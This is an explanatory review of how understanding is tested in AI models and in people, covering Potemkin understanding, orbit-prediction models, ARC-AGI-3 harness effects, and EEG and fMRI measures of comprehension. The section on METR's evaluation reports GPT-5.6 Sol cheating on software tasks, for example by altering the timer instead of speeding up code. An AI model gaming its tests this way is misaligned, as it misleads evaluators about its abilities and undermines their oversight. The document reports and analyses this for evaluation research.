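In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, de Regt and colleagues proposed giving people and machines the same exam. They adopt an ability-based account of understanding and distinguish three levels of question, which ask first for information, then for an explanation, and finally for an inference about how things would be under different circumstances. On falling objects, an examiner might ask for the value of g, then why a heavy stone falls no faster than a light one, then how far either would fall on a planet with twice the Earth's gravity. Comparing the scores of people and machines is fair only if each question demands the same thing of both.

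### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, doubt that passing a short exam shows that a model understands a concept. They argue that such exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will write every haiku wrong in the same way and will also give the wrong definition. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore catch people's misunderstandings. But if a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can answer the keystone questions correctly and still not have the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were supposedly all façade.

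In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. The lines it then wrote for an ABAB poem didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they did, it said they didn't.

To find out how common such cases were, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define each one. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

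| Task | Example | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a piece missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The last column differs from the reported rate for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers. They did this so that guessing yes or no, which is wrong half the time, would count as a rate of 1. Their rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the answers wrong.

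A sceptic could object that students also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, and tried also requiring correct answers to classification questions. This improved the models' results on further questions only modestly. To address the worry that people would fail the same tasks, they give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where the items included 40 texts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with the experts about who had committed it. Error rates for people who had given correct definitions would have made the comparison much stronger.

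They also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then classified it in a separate query. Across the nine models in this part of the study, about 11% of the classifications contradicted what the model had meant to produce. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to work through problems before answering, so language models need not all be equally inconsistent.

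In another procedure, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then marked their own answers. About 31% of the marks across all the models were wrong, and o3-mini did about as badly as the average. Claude 3.5, for example, had correctly identified second cousins in a multiple-choice question. It then wrote a question about two people, in which the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother, and answered that they were third cousins. This is right, since their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but the model marked the answer wrong.

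Mancoridis and colleagues give good reason not to assume that a model can use a concept just because it can define it correctly. But their rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o's rate is weak evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would handle a rhyme scheme.

### Predicting planets without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by treating its orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity,

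F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits gets as far as Newton.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a neural network, of the same kind used in language models, to predict the planets' positions. For solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

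Next they trained the model a little further on a new task, to see how it would generalise. Someone who has grasped Newton's law needs only a few examples to work out the forces on a planet. The researchers showed the model the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they ran the same procedure on a simple program with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

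Vafa and colleagues used an unusual kind of "what if" device. They inferred what the model had learned from how it extended a few examples, so they didn't need to look inside it or ask it to explain itself.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet with the sun at the centre, along with a number for ten of the positions, and had to fill in the rest. Nobody told the models that the numbers were forces, and most of their predictions were poor. In the sample they print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 0.00002908. Multiplying that number by the squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212, and the other visible example gives almost the same product. A solver who noticed this could predict the number for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), by dividing 0.0212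 by the squared distance there, about 657, to get roughly 0.000032.

All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked. Their failure resembles the potemkins, but the task was harder than applying a known law, because they first had to realise that the law was relevant. The sample was also small, with five solar systems per model.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained some of them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The models seemed to have recovered only as much of the position as they needed to propose legal moves. But they had learned more than a list of moves. When the new task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board,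 a model already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the same type of network without that training.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had missed Newton's law. They attributed this partly to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals were close in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added random errors to the positions during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own small mistakes.

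The improved model still didn't learn Newton's law when it could use 100 earlier positions. Its internal activity contained the dimensions of the ellipse, as if it were fitting a curve the way Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues let it use only two positions, the forces appeared in its internal activity almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's law, since a planet's present and previous positions determine the next one if the time between them is short.

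The curve-fitting version predicted orbits more accurately, so an examiner who looked only at those predictions would have preferred it, just as Dr Benchmark preferred LOOK-UP. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would do better in situations unlike its training data. Their evidence comes from inside the model, and they didn't repeat the behavioural test in which Vafa and colleagues taught the model a new task. People also had to know Newton's law already to see that two positions would be the right number.

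The original result still holds for the model that Vafa and colleagues built, but it doesn't show a limit on this type of network in general. Whether a model understands also depends on what it is supposed to understand. A system that has found the ellipses grasps something about how planets move and can handle new solar systems, but it doesn't grasp why planets move that way.

### Games without instructions

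A test can also make the player discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a screen and can take actions, but no instructions explain what the actions do or what counts as winning. In such a game, a player might notice that touching one shape changes the colour of another, and later that a door opens only when two colours match. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games are meant to require exploring, inferring the goal, building an internal model of how the game works and planning. They use no language and rely only on basic knowledge that people acquire early in life. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

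The scoring is meant to stop players from succeeding by brute force. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that in a preview version with three scored games, a program could take up to 96,000 actions in a single game, and the number of actions mattered only as a tiebreaker. With that many actions, a program can map much of a game by recording where each action leads from each screen. The full benchmark compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed, so a player who quickly learns how the game works does much better than one who tries everything.

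People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one arrangement and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement of the model quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

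The two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can keep from one turn to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and to compress a long history.

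Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other models, because they can use the same standard harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played in the standard harness. The higher score is the relevant one for judging whether any machine can work out the rules of these games. It belongs to the model and its memory together, which is a reasonable combination to test, since people also keep their memory between questions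 when their understanding is examined. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter supplies any knowledge of the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

The gap between the harnesses also casts some doubt on the low scores from earlier in the year. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Its official score therefore understated what it could grasp. But a similar tripling would have raised March's 0.50% to only 1.5%, so most of the improvement since then probably comes from the models themselves.

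ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence of understanding than the Winograd schemas did, because a player can't look up the rules of an unpublished game and has to use each discovery to choose the next move. ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them, as one would expect from a system that had worked out how a game's parts depend on one another. But these descriptions are also model output, and checking whether they guided Astra's moves requires other methods. The games also belong to one family, and developers can practise on the public ones or build others like them. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can learn new games of this type quickly, but weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar situations in general.

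### When a success may be a cheat

A complex task gives a system more ways to succeed, and some of them don't require the ability the examiner wants to test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon" on software tasks. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about two hours.

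METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has to make a program run faster and instead alters the clock that times it. The score improves but the program is as slow as before. As R&D World reports, Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
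|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

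Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underestimate it, because a model that alters the clock might also have been able to speed up the program. The cheating also isn't evidence of a general lack of understanding, since it requires a system to exploit how its score depends on the clock. Clever Hans likewise responded to something real in his questioners' posture. In both cases, the recorded success depended on something other than the understanding the examiner meant to measure.

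The final score doesn't show whether a model passed a task by cheating. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. An examiner with only the list of passed and failed tasks would have been much less likely to notice that some of the passes were cheats. OpenAI also required that its communications and legal staff approve METR's report.

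## EEG measures of understanding in people who can also be tested

An EEG records brain activity while a person is reading a sentence, before they can press a button to report that it is absurd. When researchers have both the recording and the answers from the same person, they can compare them to find out which brain waves are related to understanding.

### A wave that follows odd words

In 1980 the psychologists Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported the discovery of the N400 in *Reading Senseless Sentences*. People read sentences on a screen, one word at a time. Most ended sensibly, but some ended with a word that made no sense, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks." These words produced a negative wave, the N400, that peaked about 400 milliseconds after they appeared. A fitting word in unusually large type, as in "She put on her high heeled SHOES", produced a positive wave instead,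 so the N400 wasn't a reaction to every kind of surprise.

The response to a single word is usually too small to see among everything else the brain is doing, so researchers average over many words. They line up the recordings at the moment each word appears. At time t after that moment, the voltage on trial i is

xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t)

where s is the response to the word, which they assume is the same on every trial, and n is unrelated activity, which varies at random. Averaging N trials leaves s unchanged and divides the typical size of n by √N. Suppose that s is 5 microvolts and n is typically 20. The response is invisible on a single trial, but after 100 trials the unrelated activity has shrunk to 2 microvolts and the response stands out. Subtracting the average for fitting words from the average for odd ones gives the N400 effect. Averaging across people reduces the noise further, so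 an experiment can establish the effect for a group even if the recordings of some members are too noisy to show it.

Kutas and Hillyard found in 1984 that the N400 is larger when the ending of a sentence is less expected, even if the ending makes sense. For example, "The bill was due at the end of the hour" makes sense, but most people expect "month". Kutas and Hillyard's first suggestion, that the N400 might be a sign of readers going back over a word that made no sense, was therefore too narrow.

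Researchers still disagree about whether the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning from memory, fitting that meaning into the sentence, or both. Retrieval is easier when the sentence has already brought related ideas to mind. The difference matters when using the N400 as a sign of understanding, because a person could retrieve the meaning of every word in a contract without grasping what the contract requires.

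### Obvious errors with a small N400

If the N400 showed that a reader had noticed something wrong, it should be large whenever a sentence is plainly false. Ira Fischler and colleagues tested this in 1983 by asking people to judge simple sentences true or false. The results followed this pattern:

| Sentence | True or false | N400 at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Small |
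| A robin is a tree | False | Large |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Small |
| A robin is not a tree | True | Large |

The size of the N400 depended on whether the two nouns in a sentence belonged together, and adding "not" made no difference to it. Readers could still tell which sentences were false. Someone who used a large N400 to detect false sentences would therefore be right about the sentences without "not" and wrong about those with it.

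However, people rarely say that a robin is not a tree, because nobody thinks it is one. In 2008 Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested negated sentences that a speaker might have reason to use, such as "In moderation, drinking red wine isn't bad", and compared them with false versions that used "good" instead of "bad". This time the false word produced the larger N400. When the negation was pointless, as in saying that a baby bunny's fur isn't hard (true) or isn't soft (false), true and false words again produced similar waves. So the N400 can reflect negation, at least when the negation helps a reader anticipate the next word.

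Results from sentences with reversed roles are harder to explain. In 2003 Kuperberg and colleagues used sentences such as "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam." Readers know that eggs don't eat, but the N400 to the word "eat" was hardly larger than in a sentence about boys. Instead, the word produced a larger positive wave about 600 milliseconds later, which researchers call the P600 and had mostly associated with grammatical mistakes. The two waves can also appear together. In *Cortical Dynamics of Semantic Processing during Sentence Comprehension* (2013), Huang, Wang and colleagues found both a larger N400 and a late positive wave when the last word of a sentence was unexpected.

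A likely explanation is that eggs, breakfast and eating are associated with one another whoever is eating. Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues found something similar in 2016 with less absurd sentences, in which a waitress had served a customer or a customer had served a waitress. In 2018 they reported that the N400 in Mandarin readers did differ depending on who had which role if more time passed between the nouns and a predictable verb. Readers seem to anticipate a verb first from the people and things mentioned, and slightly later from who did what to whom.

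These exceptions matter because understanding requires grasping how parts depend on one another. The N400 is least reliable when two sentences contain the same parts and differ only in how those parts are related, as a sentence and its reversed version do. A reader may notice the error even when the N400 is small, and a large N400 doesn't show that the reader worked out what the sentence meant. The N400 is better evidence for one early step in understanding than for understanding as a whole.

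### Sorting good readers from poor ones

Most N400 experiments compare kinds of sentence rather than readers' levels of understanding. In *Neural activity tied to reading predicts individual differences in extended-text comprehension*, Mossbridge, Grabowecky and colleagues (2013) tried to find out which readers understood more. Twenty-eight students read the first 1,182 words of a novel by Émile Zola, shown one at a time at two words per second. They also saw the same words in a scrambled order. In both conditions they pressed a button whenever they saw "and", which occurred 28 times.

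Mossbridge and colleagues chose the word "and" because a reader who meets it in a story has to connect what came before with what comes next, while in a scrambled list there is nothing to connect. They subtracted the brain's response to "and" in one condition from its response in the other, hoping to remove the part that any familiar word would produce. They also transformed the voltages to locate the activity on the scalp more precisely.

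After the story, the students took a four-question test. The 15 who got three or four right counted as good comprehenders, and the other 13 as poor ones. A program trained on the recordings sorted students it hadn't been trained on into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Always guessing "good" would have been right 54% of the time. The activity that helped tell the groups apart came from the front of the scalp, 400 to 500 milliseconds after the word "and", and seemed distinct from the N400.

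This result is about individuals, which is rare in this field, but the 88% may be too high. The program first used decision trees trained on random subsets of the students to pick the ten most useful places on the scalp, then trained new trees on those ten. The students held back from each new tree had therefore probably helped to choose the places. A new group of readers would be a better test. For students who scored two or three, a single question also decided whether they were classed as good or poor, although the questions were hard to guess. Each had four options, any number of which could be correct, and students had to choose exactly the right set.

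### Recording the brain during a story

Normal speech arrives at two or three words a second, so the response to one word is still going on when the next begins. Instead of averaging, researchers can use a regression, which estimates how the EEG depends on some feature of the speech at different delays. They call this dependence neural tracking. Broderick, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of Semantic Dissimilarity Reflect the Comprehension of Natural, Narrative Speech*, used it to look for something like the N400 in people listening to an audiobook:

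1. A program called word2vec turned every word into a list of 400 numbers, giving similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts.
2. For each content word, such as a noun or verb, they averaged the lists of the words before it in the sentence. They correlated the word's own list with this average and subtracted the correlation from 1. The result is the word's semantic dissimilarity, which was usually between 0.53 and 1.06.
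3. They built a signal, u(t), which is zero except at the start of each content word, where it equals that word's dissimilarity.
4. The regression found the weights, w, that best predicted the EEG from this signal:

EEG(t) ≈ Σ w(τ) × u(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay after a word begins, and the sum runs over all the delays considered. If w were −2 at a delay of 400 milliseconds, in arbitrary units, a word with a dissimilarity of 0.9 would lower the predicted EEG by 1.8 units 400 milliseconds after it began. The weights form a curve, the temporal response function, which shows when the brain responds. Researchers can also use the weights to predict parts of the recording that weren't used to fit the regression, and measure accuracy by correlating the predicted EEG with the recorded EEG.

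Nineteen people listened to about an hour of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The curve dipped between roughly 200 and 500 milliseconds, towards the back of the head, as in an N400. The dip was missing in a group of ten people who heard the book played backwards. Broderick and colleagues also show maps for four of the people who heard both versions, and the dip appears only for the forward story. The dip also grew steadily from the least dissimilar quarter of the words to the most dissimilar, so a few very strange words can't have caused it.

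Backwards speech differs from a story in many ways besides being incomprehensible, so an experiment that kept the sound identical is more informative. Twenty-one people listened to speech buried in noise, once with a video of the speaker and once without. Seeing the speaker's face made the words much easier to make out. The dip was larger with the video, with an effect size (d′) of 0.55, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread between people. The accuracy of the EEG predictions also rose, with a d′ of 0.84. People who said they had understood more of the speech with video tended to have a larger dip (r = −0.5, negative because the dip is a negative voltage), but this correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between them.

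In a third data set, 33 people heard a different story in each ear and attended to one. They correctly answered 80% of the questions about that story and 29% of those about the other, where guessing would have given 25%. The dip was clear only for the attended story, with a d′ of 2.0.

These effect sizes give a rough estimate of how well the dip would work for one person. If the values in each condition followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify 84% of recordings correctly in the attention experiment, but only about 61% in the video experiment. The method seems much better at detecting which of two stories someone is following than how well they follow a noisy one.

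Predictions of the EEG were slightly better than chance even for the story that people ignored. Broderick and colleagues think this may be because the sound also changes at the start of a word, so a signal placed at word starts can predict responses to sound as well as to meaning. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence of understanding until researchers subtract what the sound alone can predict.

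It is also unsettled how the dip relates to the classic N400. Nine people did both the audiobook task and an ordinary N400 experiment with 300 written sentences. Those with a larger N400 tended to have a larger dip (r = 0.75), but the dip peaked earlier. The two measures also start from different properties of a word, namely how predictable it is and how much its meaning differs from that of the other words. *Semantics and syntax effects on event-related fields during speech comprehension* gives the example "The boy will eat cake", in which "cake" is easy to predict but unlike the other words in meaning.

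Another limitation of the dissimilarity score is that it uses an average, which ignores word order. "The dog chased the cat up the tree" and "The cat chased the dog up the tree" give "tree" the same score because the same words come before it. A listener who mixed up which animal was chasing the other could respond to "tree" just like one who got it right. The University of Rochester's *Brain signal indicates when you understand what you’ve been told* mentions checking that an air traffic controller has understood an instruction, but a controller who mixed up which aircraft was to wait for which might produce a normal recording. The check would also have to work from a few seconds of speech, whereas the audiobook experiment used an hour per listener.

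### A story in Frisian

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium began with a simpler feature of speech, its sound. In 2018 Jonas Vanthornhout and colleagues played people speech in different amounts of noise and measured how closely their brain activity tracked the sound of the speech. They used this to estimate how much speech people could make out, and the estimates agreed with the results of ordinary behavioural tests. In 2019 Damien Lesenfants and colleagues extended the approach to predict how much speech individual listeners could make out.

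This kind of agreement could arise even if tracking had little to do with understanding, because noise makes speech harder both to understand and to track as a sound. *Pushing the Envelope* describes experiments in which the brain also tracked reversed speech, made-up words and speech too fast to follow. *The Role of High-Level Processes for Oscillatory Phase Entrainment to Speech Sound* says that brain rhythms align even with pure tones, and that making speech unintelligible can remove the abrupt changes in sound that the brain follows.

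The Leuven group therefore tried to separate hearing from understanding. In *Heard or Understood?*, Gillis, Vanthornhout and Francart (2023) recorded EEG from 19 Dutch-speaking listeners while the same man read them a Dutch story, a Frisian story, and a Dutch story with its words shuffled into an order that made no sense. Frisian is related to Dutch and has similar grammar, but Dutch speakers who haven't learned it understand it poorly. The analysis used about seven and a half minutes of each reading.

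Tracking of the sound did not differ significantly between the three. It seems to be necessary for understanding speech but not enough to show it. Gillis and colleagues then added features that depend on the language, including a word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₁₀ P(word | the four words before it)

A word with a probability of one in ten has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 3. To measure what the language features contributed, the researchers predicted the EEG twice, once from the sounds and the starts of words and speech sounds, and once from these plus the language features. Adding the language features significantly improved the prediction only for the Dutch story, and only just (p = 0.045). The improvements didn't differ significantly between the three recordings when compared directly. The effect may be about the same size in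 all three even though it was significant in only one, so this part of the result is weaker than it first appears.

The response curves gave clearer evidence. Surprising words produced an N400-like dip in the Dutch story, with a median size about six times that for the word list and twelve times that for the Frisian story. Both differences were significant. The listeners knew the words in the list but had no story to fit them into, which suggests that the dip is related to connecting words and not just recognising them. *More than words* (Broderick, Zuk and colleagues, 2022) also studied the response while scrambling the words of a story, and Gillis and colleagues report that it disappeared as the speech became incomprehensible.

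The Frisian story was supposed to be incomprehensible, but the median listener reported understanding half of it, compared with all of the Dutch story and about a tenth of the word list. Their EEG still showed no clear dip for the Frisian story. The listeners may have overestimated how much they understood, or they may have followed the gist without understanding enough neighbouring words for surprisal to affect the EEG. In the second case, the measure missed partial understanding.

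The study also shows that the method is far from being able to judge one person's understanding. Gillis and colleagues found an N400-like dip in 17 of the 19 listeners for the Dutch story, but also in 16 for the Frisian story and 17 for the word list. A noisy curve nearly always has a lowest point between 300 and 500 milliseconds, so a dip in one person's recording is almost no evidence of whether she understood. Gillis and colleagues present their conclusions as applying to the group. They also cleaned all the recordings with a filter fitted to another part of the Dutch story, and acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

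### Understanding a changing situation

A pilot has to understand a situation that changes as she thinks about it. Psychologists call this situation awareness, and *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* summarises the three levels of it that the engineer Mica Endsley describes. The first is perceiving the things that matter, such as a falling fuel gauge. The second is understanding what they mean together, such as realising that a pump has failed. The third is predicting what will happen next, such as which engine will stop and when.

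Endsley also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A simulation freezes without warning, the displays go blank, and the operator answers questions about what is happening and what will happen next. The answers are easy to mark because the simulator holds the true state of the simulation. But the freezes interrupt the task, and they are impossible in a real aircraft.

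Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, compared SAGAT with two recordings that don't interrupt the task. Participants worked at three levels of difficulty on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which involves looking after several cockpit-like tasks at once. In another condition, they only monitored automation. The team, which included Endsley, recorded EEG from 29 people and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) from 24, with 18 people in both groups. The fNIRS method shines light through the scalp to measure changes in the blood's oxygen supply.

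They analysed the EEG with an engagement index. Researchers separate the recording into rhythms of different speeds and measure the power, or strength, of each. In its usual form, which *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes as a measure of mental workload, the index is

engagement = β / (α + θ)

where θ is the power of slow rhythms of about 4 to 8 cycles per second, α of those from 8 to 13, and β of those from 13 to 30. With powers of 6 for β, 8 for α and 4 for θ, the index is 0.5. If α fell to 4, it would rise to 0.75 although β hadn't changed.

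The engagement index measured towards the back of the head predicted SAGAT scores, even after Festa and colleagues controlled for reported workload, task difficulty, task performance and individual differences. The fNIRS measure predicted performance but not SAGAT scores. SAGAT scores were about half as high when people only monitored the automation as when they were active, and EEG measures distinguished the two situations with 76% accuracy.

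Festa and colleagues report a statistically significant link with SAGAT, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the link could still be too weak to judge a single operator. The 76% figure is for a different task, telling whether someone was active or merely watching, and its significance depends on the mix of recordings. If the three active conditions and the monitoring condition had contributed equal amounts of data, always answering "active" would have been right 75% of the time.

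The index may measure attention rather than understanding. Allowing for workload removes one important rival explanation, since researchers often use the same index to measure workload, but it doesn't rule out attention. An operator who isn't watching the screen will fail questions at all three levels, so any measure of attention should predict SAGAT scores to some extent. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* lists studies that used the same index to detect lapses of vigilance. It also describes a flight study in which the index rose in difficult conditions while pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to notice. The pilots were presumably more engaged with flying and less aware of the sounds.

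Suppose two operators watch the same gauges equally closely, but one has misread a diagram and thinks fuel is flowing from the left tank to the right when it is flowing the other way. SAGAT's questions would expose his mistake. The engagement index has no term that depends on this belief, so we have little reason to expect it to differ between the two operators. It seems more reasonable to regard the index as a measure of a condition for understanding, for which attention is the best candidate.

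Other studies make it doubtful that one brain measure will work for every task. *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction* (Festa, Bracken and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested whether people could predict hazards while driving. The fNIRS measure did follow the accuracy of their answers, while the EEG was more closely related to how fast they answered. In *The investigation of the captains neurophysiological activation*, 20 airline pilots had weaker α and θ rhythms across much of the scalp when their awareness was low. The engagement index has α and θ in its denominator, so wherever β stays the same, the index would be higher when awareness was low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a high index indicated good awareness.

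Individuals are hard to judge here too. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* reports a study of 31 people in which it was difficult to predict awareness for those whose data the model hadn't learned from. A system for real cockpits might therefore need calibrating for each pilot, which would mean first testing each pilot's awareness in some other way. Some members of Festa's team have an interest in solving such problems, because Bracken, Winder and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Situation Awareness (SA) Using Single- or Dual-Location functional Near Infrared Spectroscopy*, describe a sensor system they developed to help trainers. Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, warns from experience with pilots that valid and reliable brain measurements may be harder to get than it seems.

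### Checking recordings against answers

All these measures became accepted because they agreed with something researchers already knew, mostly from behaviour. Kutas and Hillyard knew which sentences made sense because they and their readers could understand them. Mossbridge and colleagues had a quiz, Broderick and colleagues had quizzes and ratings, and Festa and colleagues had SAGAT. The method in *An eye fixation related electroencephalography technique* depends directly on behaviour. Thirty people took part in simulated automated driving, and the researchers labelled each piece of EEG by whether the person later answered the SAGAT question correctly, so a program trained on these labels learns to predict answers.

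EEG and behavioural evidence sometimes conflict. When "A robin is not a bird" produced a small N400, researchers concluded that the N400 measured something narrower than they might have hoped, not that readers had failed to understand "not". Gillis and colleagues did question their listeners' claim to have understood half of the Frisian story, but self-ratings are weak behavioural evidence, and a few questions about the plot would have been a better check than a longer recording.

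A brain measure could still be better than the test that validated it. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold before anyone had reason to trust them, but people now trust thermometers more than that sense. Behavioural tests of understanding have faults that a recording might avoid. Ergin, Kries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring naturalistic speech comprehension in real time* that questions asked after a story also test memory, that people can guess some answers, and that one score for a whole passage doesn't show when a listener got lost.

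An unreliable test can even make a good recording look bad. In the standard formula for this effect,

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly how consistent a measure's results would be if it were repeated. If a short quiz had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfectly reliable recording that matched understanding exactly would correlate with the quiz at only about 0.71. So a modest correlation doesn't prove that the recording measures understanding poorly.

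But people came to trust thermometers because they gave closely matching readings and fitted into a theory of heat. EEG measures of understanding do neither yet. The awareness studies point to different rhythms in different tasks, and researchers still dispute what the N400 reflects. Until that changes, when a recording conflicts with a careful behavioural test, there is usually more reason to doubt the recording.

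An EEG recording can still add information that a person's answers don't contain, most clearly about timing. If a reader says that eggs don't eat toast, her answer shows only that she noticed the error. The small N400 and the later P600 suggest that she noticed it after an early stage in which "eggs" and "eat" seemed to go together. In Broderick and colleagues' experiment with two stories, listeners whose EEG response peaked earlier tended to answer more questions correctly (r = −0.7).

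An EEG can also run continuously, whereas SAGAT samples a few moments and disrupts them. Some behavioural tests are continuous too. Ergin and colleagues built a slider that listeners squeeze or open between finger and thumb to report how much they are following, and it takes a reading every 4 milliseconds. They checked it against summaries, questions and ratings, using speech at up to five times its normal speed. The slider relies on people's sense of their own understanding, which can be wrong, and it gives them a second task. But it was designed to work with EEG equipment, so researchers could use it to test whether a brain measure rises and falls with comprehension from moment to moment, which a single score at the end can't show.

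The third advantage of a recording is that it may not require a response. This is convenient for a pilot, who could answer questions when she isn't flying. For an infant, or a patient who can't move or speak, a recording may be the only way to get evidence. But researchers then can't check it against the person's answers, so its value depends on how well the method works for individuals and how closely the person's brain resembles the brains of people who could be tested.

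## Brain recordings of people who cannot answer

Doctors check whether a patient with a severe brain injury understands speech by asking them to do something simple, such as squeezing a hand. A patient who does nothing may not have understood, or may have understood and been unable to move. Doctors often can't tell which from behaviour alone, so these patients provide the strongest argument for recording the brain.

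Doctors classify these patients by their visible behaviour. A patient in a coma doesn't open their eyes. A patient in a vegetative state sometimes opens their eyes but shows no sign of awareness. A minimally conscious patient shows some sign of awareness, such as watching a moving object, and may or may not follow commands. If a patient doesn't visibly follow commands but a brain recording shows them following one mentally, researchers call the condition cognitive motor dissociation.

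### Imagining a game of tennis

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a road accident. They put her in a functional MRI scanner and asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home, for 30 seconds at a time with rests in between. When healthy volunteers imagine playing tennis, activity rises in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. When they imagine walking through their homes, it rises in other regions, including one that deals with places. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns in response to the same instructions.

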